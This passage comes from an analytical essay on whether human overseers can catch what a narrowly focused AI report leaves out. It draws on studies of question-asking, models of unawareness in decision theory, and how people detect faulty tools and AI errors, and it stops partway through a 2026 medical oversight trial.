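The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than for the second. The gap of 2.8 concepts on the hard manual is small compared with the standard deviation of 7.6 within each group. The gap became clearer after Miyake and Norman adjusted for how talkative each student was, measured by the questions students asked while learning an unfamiliar board game. The adjustment is reasonable because the novices who received the hard manual had been the most talkative group during the game. But even those novices asked a dozen real questions each.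 The largest effect in the experiment is that less than an hour of training removed most of the questions about easy material.

Counting questions does not show whether they are good. Arthur Graesser, Brent Olde and colleagues therefore studied what people ask when a machine breaks. Their first experiment used six devices, including, according to Global Cognition, a door lock, a toaster and a car's clutch. In *Individual Differences in Reasoning about Broken Devices*, Lu, Olde and colleagues (2001) report that 108 students read an illustrated text about each device, learned how it was malfunctioning, and wrote questions. For the lock, the key turned but the bolt did not move.

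Students who understood the devices better asked more about parts that could explain the fault. Those in the top third of the group on technical knowledge tended to concentrate on one or two parts and on how one event caused the next. Those in the bottom third asked about most of the parts, hoping that one would matter, and rarely asked about causes.

Lu and colleagues then repeated the task with 40 students and five of the devices while a camera tracked the students' eyes. The students read for three minutes and asked questions aloud for 90 seconds. They later averaged 18.6 out of 30 on a test of how the devices worked, where guessing would give 10. Their scores correlated at 0.45 with the number of questions they asked about plausible faults, and at 0.43 with how often they looked at those faults.

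With a correlation of 0.45, understanding devices accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Students who scored high on general science asked 7.7 questions about plausible faults, compared with 6.0 for those who scored low. Personality seems to have mattered too. Students who scored high on openness, a trait related to creativity, asked 8.2 such questions, compared with 5.5 for those who scored low. So even a well-informed overseer may not ask good questions.

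Graesser and Person recorded graduate students tutoring undergraduates on difficult topics in a research methods course. A student asked 21.1 questions in a typical session of under an hour, but only 0.17 per hour in lectures for the same course. This difference of more than a hundredfold is too large to be explained by what the students knew. In tutoring, they had the tutor's full attention and no classmates to embarrass them. People who can question an AI in private have the same advantages, so it may be easy to get questions from some people who seem to know too little to ask them.

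But students who asked more questions did not score higher on examinations. In the first half of the course, weaker students asked more, with a correlation of −0.56 between the number of questions and examination scores. In the second half, the correlation was −0.12, too small to be statistically significant. The proportion of questions about reasons, procedures and consequences correlated positively with scores, at 0.47 in the second half. Such questions were uncommon, though, and judges put 70% of all the students' questions at the shallowest of five levels.

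Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994), in *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, concluded that the quality of a student's questions was only a marginal indicator of understanding. The quality of the student's answers to the tutor was more reliable. The proportion of answers that were wrong, vague or missing correlated at −0.52 with examination scores. Both papers report the same average number of questions per session and appear to use the same recordings, so this is not independent confirmation.

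The tutoring results weaken premise 2 less than they seem to. Person and colleagues measured understanding mostly with examinations and course grades, which depend on answering questions set by someone else. A student could answer those well and still be poor at finding new ones, and the studies did not test for this.

Asking is also harder for the manager than it was for the people in these experiments. The students with the text editor had a manual, and the researchers told them to say their questions aloud. The students with the broken lock knew that it was broken. The tutors and their students had a list of topics for each session. Nobody told the manager to ask questions, and the pump report contained no sign that anything was wrong with the river. If technical knowledge helps people find a fault they know exists, it presumably also helps them suspect one without being told, but these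 studies do not show how much.

### Why a clear answer can end the search

C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that people often use a feeling of clarity to decide when to stop investigating. When a subject seems clear, they conclude that they have understood it and move on. The habit is sensible because nobody has time to investigate everything fully, but a subject can seem clear to people who do not understand it. Nguyen's main worry is that others can exploit this. A conspiracy theory may seem to explain everything, and a simple numerical score may make a complicated institution look easy to judge. Such errors are hard to correct because people who feel that a matter is clear no longer have a motive to check it.

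Nguyen's examples involve misleading clarity, whereas the pump report is clear and correct, so the manager is right to stop thinking about the pump. The danger is that the report's clarity may also make the manager feel that the whole intake is under control, although the report dealt with only one decision about it.

The tutoring data provide some evidence that people's sense of their own understanding is unreliable. Person and colleagues found that when tutors asked students whether they understood, students replied positively 57% of the time, negatively 7% of the time, and otherwise did not answer. Politeness may explain many of the positive replies. How often students said they understood was almost uncorrelated with their examination scores (0.07) and final grades (0.05). How often they said they did not understand had a correlation of 0.42 with examination scores, meaning that better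 students were more likely to report that something was still unclear.

This suggests that decision-sufficient explanations could reduce questioning even among people who know enough to ask. A long, untidy report contains unresolved details, some of them worth asking about, which a decision-sufficient explanation leaves out by design. However, none of these studies compared the two kinds of report, and a long report might just as easily leave its reader too tired to ask anything.

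### The novice who asks the right question

A serious objection to premise 2 is that some very good questions come from people who know almost nothing. In 1943 Edwin Land, the co-founder of Polaroid, took a photograph of his three-year-old daughter, and she asked why she could not see it straight away. Land said that her question led him to invent instant photography. An expert would have been less likely to ask it, because experts knew that photographs had to be developed in a darkroom.

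Miyake and Norman's experiment gives the objection some support, because the trained students asked far fewer questions about the easy manual. Most of the questions they no longer asked were presumably not worth asking. But experts who stop asking about the basics will also miss the occasional basic point that everyone has got wrong.

Novices can also probe deeply by repeatedly asking "why?", because each new question requires little more than the previous answer. *In memory of Naomi Miyake* (Norman, 2015) describes a later study in which Miyake asked people how a sewing machine works and then kept asking why. Eventually even the greatest experts had to admit that they did not understand. Norman compares this to the "Five Whys" at Toyota, where staff trace a problem to its root by asking why it happened, then why that happened, and so on.

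How far asking why would take the manager depends on what wore out the pump. If the solvent had corroded it, the question would lead to the river in one or two steps. In the original story the wear has nothing to do with the contamination, so the manager could keep asking why indefinitely and learn only about sand, bearings and maintenance schedules. Repeatedly asking why can explain a topic in more detail, but it doesn't lead to topics that have no causal connection with it.

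An even simpler question could lead the AI to mention the river: "Is there anything else I should know about the town's water?" It presupposes almost nothing, and anyone can ask it. Like a request for whatever bears on safe water, it leaves the AI to decide what is relevant. It therefore helps if the AI left the reading out only because its task was too narrow, but not if the AI wrongly believes the reading is unimportant.

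Famous naive questions are also a biased sample, because people remember the few that worked. The low-knowledge students who asked about nearly every part of a broken lock would sometimes have named the right one. Answering that many questions about a lock takes little time, but a water system has thousands of parts. A novice's question is most valuable when somebody nearby has the broad understanding to recognise it. Land's daughter had a listener who knew enough chemistry and optics to see that her question was worth years of work.

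### How much understanding each kind of question needs

The requirements differ so much between questions that premise 2 cannot be true or false of all of them together.

| Question | What the asker needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there anything else I should know?" | Almost nothing | The AI decides what counts |
| "Why is the pump worn?" | The answer already given | Leads only to causes of the wear |
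| "Would you still replace it if failures were rarer?" | A grasp of what the advice depends on | Stays within the pump decision |
| "Which part caused this breakdown?" | Knowledge of how the parts affect one another | Starts only after something has visibly failed |
| "Is the river clean?" | General knowledge of rivers and pollution | Something has to bring it to mind |
| "Will the solvent damage the new seals?" | Knowledge of the leak and of how solvents affect seals | Hard to ask without the omitted reading |

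Premise 2 holds for the last question. A manager who has never heard of the leak has no reason to ask about this solvent and these seals, and the explanation omitted the leak. Premise 2 fails for the first three questions, which a person can ask with the pump report and very little else.

The question about the river would have protected the town, but the manager does not need the upstream reading to ask it, so the premise needs rewording. Ordinary knowledge about rivers and factories is enough, and most water utility managers surely have that. But they may have nothing that prompts them to use it on the day they approve the pump. The pump report does not provide such a prompt, and its clarity may even discourage the manager from looking for one.

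## Decisions that nobody has posed

The manager who approves the new pump is *unaware* of contamination, meaning that they don't have the possibility in mind. Someone who is uncertain has it in mind but doesn't know whether it has happened. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who practised decades before anyone had heard of AIDS and did not foresee such a disease. Asking her what AIDS was would have ended her unawareness without giving her the answer, because she would then have known that she didn't know.

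In *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, Svetlova and van Elst (2012) distinguish unawareness from two milder kinds of ignorance. Under *risk*, people know what might happen and how likely it is. Under *ambiguity*, they know what might happen but not how likely it is. A manager facing ambiguity might put the chance of contamination somewhere between 5% and 15%, and could narrow that range by collecting data. A manager who is unaware that contamination is possible has no such range, and so has no reason to collect the data.

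### What a missing question costs

Suppose the river is contaminated 10% of the time. Drawing contaminated water costs the town $500,000, and closing the intake costs $20,000 whether or not the water is clean.

A manager who knows the state of the river closes the intake only when the water is contaminated, and has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. A manager who considers the choice without knowing the state of the river always closes the intake and loses 20, because leaving it open has an expected loss of 0.1 × 500 = 50. A manager who never thinks of the choice leaves the intake open by default, and has an expected loss of 50.

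The loss from missing the answer is therefore 18, the difference between 20 and 2, and missing the question adds another 30. The unaware manager could avoid that additional loss without learning anything about the river, just by considering whether to close the intake.

The split depends on the numbers, though. If the river were contaminated only 3% of the time, the average loss from leaving the intake open would be 15, less than the loss from closing it. A manager who considered the choice and had to guess would leave the intake open, like the manager who never thought of it. In general, if *p* is the probability of contamination, *H* the harm and *c* the loss from closing, missing the question adds an average loss of *pH* − *c* when that is positive and nothing otherwise.

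But people who think of a question can usually do more than guess. Suppose that a reliable laboratory test costs 1.

| Manager | What the manager does | Expected loss at 10% | Expected loss at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the state of the river | Closes only if contaminated | 2 | 0.6 |
| Considers the choice and can test | Tests, then closes if contaminated | 3 | 1.6 |
| Considers the choice and cannot test | Takes the better gamble | 20 | 15 |
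| Never thinks of the choice | Leaves the intake open | 50 | 15 |

With a test available, thinking of the question saves 47 at 10% and 13.4 at 3%. The manager would save 30 of the 47 even without the test, but the whole 13.4 comes from the test, which the manager would have no reason to order without first thinking of the question.

The two kinds of ignorance also lead people to value information differently. A manager who is uncertain about the river would pay up to 18 for a perfect test when the probability is 10%. The unaware manager stands to lose the most but would pay nothing, because no decision they have thought of depends on the result.

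The figure of 50 also assumes that the intake stays open by default. If it closed automatically whenever a daily test failed, an unaware manager would do almost as well as an informed one, so the outcome depends heavily on who sets the defaults and who decides which choices the manager is given.

### Why one list of states is not enough

Standard decision theory has no obvious way to represent the manager who loses 50. In the earlier table of four states, a manager who knows only the condition of the pump considers both clean and contaminated water possible. The model therefore assumes that the manager weighs the risk of contamination, and predicts that they will close the intake and lose 20.

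The model also implies that people who don't know something always know that they don't know it. Some economists tried to represent unawareness by dropping this feature. In an example that Dekel and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a dog barks if a man breaks into a house, and a cat howls if a strange dog does. One night there is silence. Sherlock Holmes infers that nobody came in, but Watson misses what the silence means and still considers all three possibilities open. The mathematics then implies that Watson doesn't know there was a human intruder and doesn't know that he doesn't know, which looks like unawareness. But it also implies that Watson is aware of being unaware of a human intruder, which makes no sense, because he could hardly have that thought without thinking of the intruder.

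Dekel and colleagues proved that the problem is general. They begin with three conditions that any account of unawareness should meet:

- If people are unaware of something, they don't know it, and they don't know that they don't know it.
- Nobody can know that they are unaware of some particular thing.
- If people are unaware of something, they are also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose that the manager is unaware of contamination, and call that fact *U*. By the third condition, the manager is unaware of *U*. By the first, the manager doesn't know that they don't know *U*. But by the second, nobody can ever know *U*, so "the manager does not know *U*" is true in every state, and the manager doesn't know it. Standard models assume that people know everything that is true in every state, so in those models nobody is ever unaware of anything.

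Even without that assumption, another common one causes trouble, namely that people know whatever follows from what they know. It implies that anyone who knows anything also knows what is true in every state. A manager who was unaware of the solvent would then know nothing, not even that the pump was worn.

Some models avoid both assumptions and satisfy all three conditions. Dekel and colleagues reject these too, because they add the modest requirement that a person who is aware of something should know trivial truths about it, for example that if the pump is worn then it is worn. In a model with one list of states, every trivial truth corresponds to the whole list. If the manager fails to know one trivial truth, they fail to know all of them, and so they are unaware of everything.

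They trace the difficulty to the two uses of states in these models. States describe how the world might be, both according to the economist who builds the model and according to the person in it. If that person has not thought of something, their descriptions should leave it out.

Two papers dispute that a single list must fail. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that real unawareness violates the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state, so that assumption cannot refute the model. Rathke revises the assumption and keeps the single list. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) separates three notions of awareness and argues that a single list may be inadequate for only one of them. Even if these replies succeed, the ordinary table of states and payoffs still needs some change before it can describe the manager.

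### Several lists of states

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, use a separate list of states for each vocabulary someone might use to describe the world. The two facts in the water example give four lists. The fullest has four states, one for each combination of whether the pump is worn and whether the water is contaminated. The other three lists mention only the pump, only the water, or neither. A rule converts a state from a fuller list to a shorter one by deleting whatever the shorter list's vocabulary cannot express, so "worn and contaminated" becomes "worn" in the pump-only list.

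The real situation is a state in the fullest list, but the states a person considers possible may come from a shorter list. After reading the pump report, the manager considers only the state "worn" possible. They know that the pump is worn because it is worn in every state they consider possible. The description of "worn" doesn't mention contamination, so contamination is neither true nor false in that state. The manager therefore doesn't know that the river is contaminated, and doesn't know that they don't know.

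This satisfies the three conditions without making the manager ignorant of everything. "The water is either clean or contaminated" is true only in states that can express contamination, so the manager can fail to know it and still know that the pump is either worn or sound. A single list would treat these two trivial truths as the same.

In this model, people who are unaware of a possibility are also unaware of its opposite. The unaware manager has not thought to ask whether the river is clean, let alone concluded that it is. Heifetz and colleagues point out that their model therefore represents awareness of questions as well as of facts.

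The model also allows people to have different vocabularies and to think about each other's. In one example, the owner of a firm knows that it may face a lawsuit but has not thought of an innovation that would raise its value, while the buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Both can be rational and still be pleased with the same price, because each has overlooked something the other has considered. The difference between the AI and the manager is more one-sided, since the AI has the fuller list. The manager cannot infer from the AI's silence that the river is clean without having thought of contamination.

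### When a new possibility comes to mind

Ordinary learning removes possibilities. If the manager knows that the river may be contaminated and a test comes back clean, Bayesian updating eliminates the contaminated states and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. Becoming aware of something adds possibilities, and Bayesian updating doesn't specify how to handle them.

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for building the list of states from the acts people think they can take and the consequences they think could follow. A state assigns a consequence to every act, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Thinking of a third consequence increases the number from four to nine. If people instead think of a third act, the number increases from four to eight, because each old state splits in two according to what the new act would lead to.

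People can also discover that an act may cause something they already knew about but thought the act could not cause. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and yellow fever but had not connected them.

In all these cases, Karni and Vierø's rule preserves the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. Suppose the manager expects the next interruption to the water supply to come from a pump failure (60%), a burst main (30%) or a power cut (10%). The manager then realises that contamination could also interrupt the supply, and gives that a probability of 20%. The other three keep their ratio of 6:3:1 and fall to 48%, 24% and 8%.

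The rule provides no way to choose the 20%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory provides no way to choose people's initial probabilities either. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the manager needs that missing number most. With the costs above and no test, the manager should close the intake if the probability of contamination is above 4% and leave it open if it is below.

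Preserving the ratios is also less compelling when the new possibility comes with evidence about the old ones. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, imagines a patient who has disease A with probability 1/2, and B or C with probability 1/4 each. A doctor explains that C has two variants, which the patient had never thought of, and that tests have excluded one. A should remain twice as likely as B, because the news favours neither. If the patient considers the two variants equally likely before excluding one, the probabilities of A, B and C become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

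The case is different when news divides every possibility a person had already considered. In the earlier example where the solvent also corroded the pump, a manager who had thought only about whether the pump was worn would have no prior belief about how wear related to contamination. Piermont's rule then allows almost any new probability that the pump is worn. Becoming aware of the leak doesn't settle that probability, so the manager has to work out the connection from what they know about solvents and pumps.

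Experiments suggest that people often keep the old ratios. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025) found no systematic departure from Karni and Vierø's rule when the new situation contained elements of the old one. When participants thought the whole situation might have changed, they eventually abandoned their old model. An overseer who discovers one unforeseen danger has to decide which case applies without help from the rule.

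### Knowing that something is missing

People can know that they are unaware of something without knowing what it is. Dekel and colleagues find this quite plausible, and their second condition only rules out knowing what the particular thing is. A sensible manager will assume that there are dangers to the water supply they have never thought of.

People can expect to make discoveries that they cannot yet imagine, and this expectation can affect what they do. Karni and Vierø (2014) describe decision-makers who have beliefs about how likely such a discovery is and who attach a value to consequences that they cannot describe and that may not exist. A manager who expected the unknown consequences to be bad might pay for a second water supply or avoid commitments that would be hard to reverse.

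The economist George Shackle doubted that probabilities could deal well with possibilities that nobody has listed. Svetlova and van Elst explain his argument that adding a sixth hypothesis to a list of five forces people to lower the probabilities of the original five. If the list is never complete, any of its probabilities may have to be revised. People can reserve some probability for "something else", but they have little basis for choosing how much.

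Knowing that one is unaware of something supports general precautions and regular time spent looking for problems, but it rarely shows where to look. If the manager suspects that something is wrong with the river but not what, they have nearly asked the right question, and may close the intake and lose 20 instead of 50. But a general suspicion about the water applies just as much to the reservoir that would replace the river. It could also apply to the pipes and the treatment works, and the manager cannot close all of them.

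The economist Israel Kirzner drew a related distinction between search and discovery in *Entrepreneurial Discovery and the Competitive Market Process* (1997). People *search* for information they know they lack, whereas they *discover* something when they are surprised to find that they had overlooked it, although it was available. The manager can order a search of the river only after thinking of contamination.

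### A gorilla in the data

A narrow task may make such discoveries less likely, even for people who have all the data. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested this with an invented dataset of the body mass index and one day's step count of 1,786 people. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a waving gorilla. They asked one group of students to test three specific hypotheses, for example that men and women differed in their average number of steps. They asked the other group only what they could conclude from the data.

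Students without hypotheses found the gorilla more often, with an odds ratio of 4.8. Yanai and Lercher describe them as almost five times more likely to find it, but the odds ratio here is larger than the ratio of probabilities. For example, if 25% of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that about 62% of the others did, about 2.5 times the proportion.

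This analysis included only 33 students. If the instructions had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 3.4% of the time. *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, uses the experiment to show why results just under the usual 5% threshold are weak evidence. By one standard bound, a figure of 3.4% favours a real effect over chance by at most about three to one. Yanai and Lercher also report that, among 44 students, those with hypotheses were more likely to give up early or never start, but this difference was not statistically significant.

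In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object to the interpretation. They argue that nobody looks at data without some expectation, and that a gorilla in health data is no more a scientific discovery than a gorilla-shaped cloud would be in meteorology. In an experiment they discuss, 83% of radiologists looking for nodules in lung scans missed a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. Felin and colleagues say the radiologists would presumably have found it if someone had asked them to look for anything unusual. In a second reply, *Data bias* (2021), they add that data become meaningful only in response to people's questions and theories.

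The objection about relevance is a good one, because everyone recognises a gorilla, but people may need years of training to see that a pattern in real data matters. But the argument about expectations supports the worry about decision-sufficient explanations. If the question people are asking largely determines what they notice, an adviser who sends them only the pump question also directs their attention away from the river.

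Yanai and Lercher also asked the students with hypotheses whether they could conclude anything else from the data. Many of these students still didn't plot the data, even though they had the complete dataset. If the effect is real, an overseer who adds "Is there anything else?" to the end of a narrow task may not learn much more. The experiment did not test what happens when someone has already removed the gorilla from the data, which is closer to the manager's position.

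Yanai and Lercher's own research provides an example with real data. Their group measured gene activity in the embryos of five species of worm to find out how genes regulate one another. They found a distinctive stage of development that they had not been looking for. A summary containing only what the original question required might well have left that stage out.

### Which topics scientists study

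If AI draws people towards questions that have already been posed, they might work on a narrower range of topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, looked for this pattern in 41.3 million natural science papers. They used a language model to identify which papers had used AI in their research. They then placed papers in a mathematical space where similar topics lie close together, and measured how widely the papers spread.

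Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics and was concentrated in areas with plenty of data. Follow-up work also involved 22% less engagement between scientists.

The study, published in *Nature*, describes AI adoption as shrinking the range of topics, but its data cannot establish that AI was the cause, because scientists were not randomly assigned to use it. Machine learning needs data, so scientists who already worked on popular topics with large datasets had more reason to adopt it. The range could therefore have been narrower before they adopted AI. Well-funded laboratories may also have been quicker to use AI and more productive for other reasons.

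Even if AI did cause the narrowing, the papers would not show how. Some scientists may have stopped thinking of neglected questions, while others thought of them but chose topics where AI made publishing easier. Only the first group would be unaware in the way the manager is. A randomised trial of access to AI tools could help show whether AI caused the narrowing, but to tell the two groups apart, researchers would also have to record the questions that scientists considered and decided not to pursue.

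## Noticing that the AI's model is wrong

In the earlier example of a model error, a faulty vibration sensor makes a pump in good condition look worn. The manager would have read the same explanation if the pump really had been worn, so he or she can't detect the error from the explanation.

People notice a mistake in advice when the advice conflicts with something they expected for another reason. An explanation that comes entirely from the AI's model will agree with the recommendation even when the model is wrong.

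### Why checking needs a second source

Evidence can reveal a fault only if it is more likely to appear when there is a fault than when there isn't. Say that 5% of the AI's reports of wear come from faulty sensors on sound pumps. Reading the explanation leaves that figure at 5%. But the pump also has a thermometer on its bearings, which the AI doesn't use. The bearings run hot in 90% of worn pumps and in 10% of sound ones, and today they are cool. The probability that the pump is sound is now

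0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

Replacing a sound pump wastes $34,000, the difference between the $40,000 price and the $6,000 expected cost of keeping it. If a full inspection costs $3,000, it isn't worthwhile when the chance that the pump is sound is 5%, because it would save only $1,700 on average. At 32%, it would save about $10,900. The thermometer reading therefore gives the manager a good reason to check whether the AI is wrong, though it doesn't prove that it is.

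A decision-sufficient explanation tends to leave out this kind of evidence. If the AI's model assumes the vibration sensor is reliable, the temperature cannot change its recommendation, so the temperature is irrelevant under that model. Communication engineers deal with a similar problem by adding a parity bit to a message, which records whether the number of ones is odd or even. The bit adds nothing to a message that arrives intact, but it lets the receiver detect a single flipped digit, which could go unnoticed in a message cut to the minimum.

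At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators had no good second way to check its position. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed, because the panel light depended on the electrical command to the valve and not on its position. Thermometers on the pipe beyond the valve did show high temperatures, but the operators put these down to a small leak they already knew about. More than two hours passed before a supervisor who had just arrived had someone close a backup valve.

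So a conflict only helps if someone notices it and takes it seriously. The study of student drop-outs by Spillner and colleagues suggests that people look much harder when they disagree with an AI. Participants made their own choice before they saw the AI's. When the two matched, participants almost never changed their minds, and they took only about half as long over their final decision, after the researchers allowed for other factors. This is a sensible way to save effort, but if a person and an AI make the same mistake, the person is unlikely to look again.

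### People who could check

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take hotline calls and decide whether to investigate possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. In every case, staff also had a source of information other than the score. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, partly because database queries returned zeros instead of the real figures. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

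When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases in which it was too low, but only around 30% of the other cases in that range. Among the cases that should have carried the tool's strongest warning, the rate of investigation hardly varied with the displayed score, even when that score was more than 12 points too low. Later home visits suggest that the workers were right. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

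Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case with the strongest warning. They investigated 66% of the cases that displayed this warning and 57% of those where it was a mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers had heard the call and could open the records themselves, which showed a family's correct history even if the tool had misread it. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, so new recruits might not do as well.

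However, the results are weaker evidence of error detection than they look, because a worker who ignored the score and relied on the call would have produced much the same pattern. The workers did use the scores to some extent, since their decisions followed them more closely after the tool arrived, but they could have made the right choice without ever thinking that a particular score was wrong. They corrected many of the tool's errors one at a time, but they don't seem to have worked out that the tool had a fault, and the fault remained.

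An experiment at the University of Maryland varied the second source directly. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) asked 95 people to judge a computer's answers to factual questions, each given with a supporting passage. One question was which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The computer answered Alicia Vikander and supplied a passage about the film. Vikander is Swedish, but the answer looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that.

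Without that kind of background, participants accepted 61% of the wrong answers. When the researchers added a paragraph containing the missing fact, participants accepted 47% of the wrong answers and still accepted nearly 90% of the right ones. The benefit depended on the paragraph's content. In another version of the experiment, some paragraphs were useful and others were on topic but unhelpful. Participants who got the unhelpful ones accepted 60% of the wrong answers. They also accepted only 74% of the right answers, compared with 93% when the paragraph was useful.

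The useful paragraphs were decision-sufficient explanations for a different decision, whether to believe the answer. Such explanations can be short, which is encouraging. But the researchers knew what each reader needed, because they took the paragraphs from a dataset that already identified the necessary facts. An AI that wrongly believed Vikander was Danish would have no reason to mention her nationality, or would get it wrong.

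Even with the right fact in front of them, participants accepted almost half of the wrong answers. Highlighting the key sentences made no difference. The background also seemed to make people more confident in their judgements, whether they were right or wrong. The system was a small language model that got about three-quarters of such questions right. Models in 2026 are far better at them, so the experiment is still of interest mainly for what it shows about how people check an answer.

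### Knowing how the machine works

One extra fact is enough to expose an error if someone knows which fact to look for. An overseer usually doesn't know, so they may need to understand the system well enough to notice several kinds of fault.

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to use an invented control panel with switches, buttons and lights. Half of them first learned how it worked from a *Star Trek* story in which power flowed from the ship through a booster and then through one of two accumulators to the phasers, the ship's weapons. The other half learned by rote. Both groups then memorised the same ten procedures, eight of which were for malfunctions.

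A week later, the people who knew how the device worked carried out 78% of the procedures correctly, compared with 71% for the rote group. The groups differed more in how often they noticed that a step was pointless. If the booster had failed, its light stayed dark when the power came on and no later step could work, but the procedure they had learned still included the firing steps. In one such case, 72% of those who understood the device took a shortcut, compared with 32% of the rote group. In another, the figures were 56% and 21%.

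Most people in both groups mishandled one fault, the failure of the phasers themselves. The light for the main accumulator was on, which meant that switching to the other accumulator was useless, but they tried it anyway. Those who understood the device had the knowledge they needed but mostly didn't apply it. After a week, only 11% of them handled this fault correctly, which was no better than the rote group's 21%.

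In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures while thinking aloud. On their first run through the malfunctions, those who didn't know how the device worked tried an average of 23.1 actions per malfunction, compared with 9.2 for those who did. The people without this knowledge were also more likely to call the device random or to suspect the experimenters of tricking them. They had trouble telling a fault from normal behaviour because they didn't know what the device should do.

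In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras (1984) then tested which part of the explanation had helped. People who had learned how the controls connected to the parts needed an average of 6.3 actions, with or without the *Star Trek* story. People who had not learned this needed an average of 21.0. Some people in this second group had studied a text of similar length about the imaginary physics of phasers, but they did not do reliably better than those who had studied nothing.

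Studies of real technicians had found similar results. *Review and Evaluation of Empirical Research in Troubleshooting* (1985), by Nancy Morris and William Rouse, found that teaching people the theory behind a system often did little to help them find faults in it. Training was more useful when it showed them how to apply what they knew to the search. This may be why the students who understood broken devices best asked about one or two suspect parts, as described earlier. A course in fluid dynamics would probably not help the manager catch the faulty sensor, but knowing that worn bearings run hot might.

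Teaching overseers how the AI reaches its conclusions can backfire. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some also saw the calculation, which added $350,000 for every bathroom.

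The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was much too high. People who could see the model's calculation stayed closer to this price than people who could not. Those who saw the simplest version of the calculation were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood the calculation, but this didn't help them correct the price.

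Readers could have noticed the error from the calculation, because it valued the bathrooms of a one-bedroom apartment at more than $1 million. But they would see that this was absurd only by comparing it with what they knew about apartments, since the calculation shows how the model reached its prediction whether the prediction is good or bad. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the figures had distracted people from the strange layout. When they added a note pointing out which apartments were unusual, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. People also corrected the visible model better in an experiment where they had estimated every price before hearing about the model.

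Much of this depends on one apartment that the researchers invented. The first two experiments found no clear difference in how far people departed from the model's price for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. But the result for the invented apartment held up when the researchers repeated the test with new participants. It is good evidence that showing people more of a model does not necessarily help them catch its mistakes.

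### Acting without a diagnosis

If people are so unreliable at working out what has gone wrong, perhaps they shouldn't have to. Nuclear plants moved in this direction after Three Mile Island. Their emergency procedures had mostly been *event-based*, meaning that operators first identified the accident and then followed the instructions for it. At Three Mile Island, the reactor's cooling system was losing water through the stuck valve, but a misleading water level made the operators think it had too much, so they cut back the emergency supply. Following instructions for the wrong accident can make the real one worse, and no one can write instructions for every combination of failures.

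American regulators required plants to rewrite these procedures, and the new ones were *symptom-based*. Operators check whether the reactor has shut down, whether water is cooling the core and whether the containment building is holding, and they restore whatever is failing without first having to find the cause.

A symptom-based procedure uses the kind of coarse partition described earlier. A stuck valve and a cracked pipe can go in the same group if both require more water, and an operator who can't tell them apart will still do the right thing. This is a strong argument for decision-sufficient instructions in an emergency, when people are under stress and delay is dangerous. But plants kept some diagnosis. The procedures for Westinghouse reactors, for example, still include steps that sort accidents by type, with parallel checks on the basic safety functions.

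Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Peter Lewis tested nuclear plant crews on two simulated emergencies, choosing versions that the written procedures did not fully address. Their 1994 report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (NUREG/CR-6208), covers 38 simulator runs by crews from two plants. In one emergency, coolant leaked from the reactor into a connected low-pressure system, and in the other the plant lost its normal means of removing heat.

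The procedures were designed to work without the crews diagnosing the problem, but the crews also formed their own view of what was happening and planned ahead. In a number of cases, this enabled them to deal with problems that the procedures had missed. The study had no comparison group of crews who lacked this understanding, so it can't show how much difference the understanding made.

Those crews also had a control room full of instruments, and symptom-based procedures never required them to rely on a single summary of the plant's condition. The manager, by contrast, may have only an AI's recommendation about a pump. The water utility's equivalent is the daily test that automatically closes the intake, which works well for harms that someone has thought to measure.

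### When people doubt themselves

A medical trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 suggests that even people who form a sound independent judgement may give it up. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students (37.5% were students) to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

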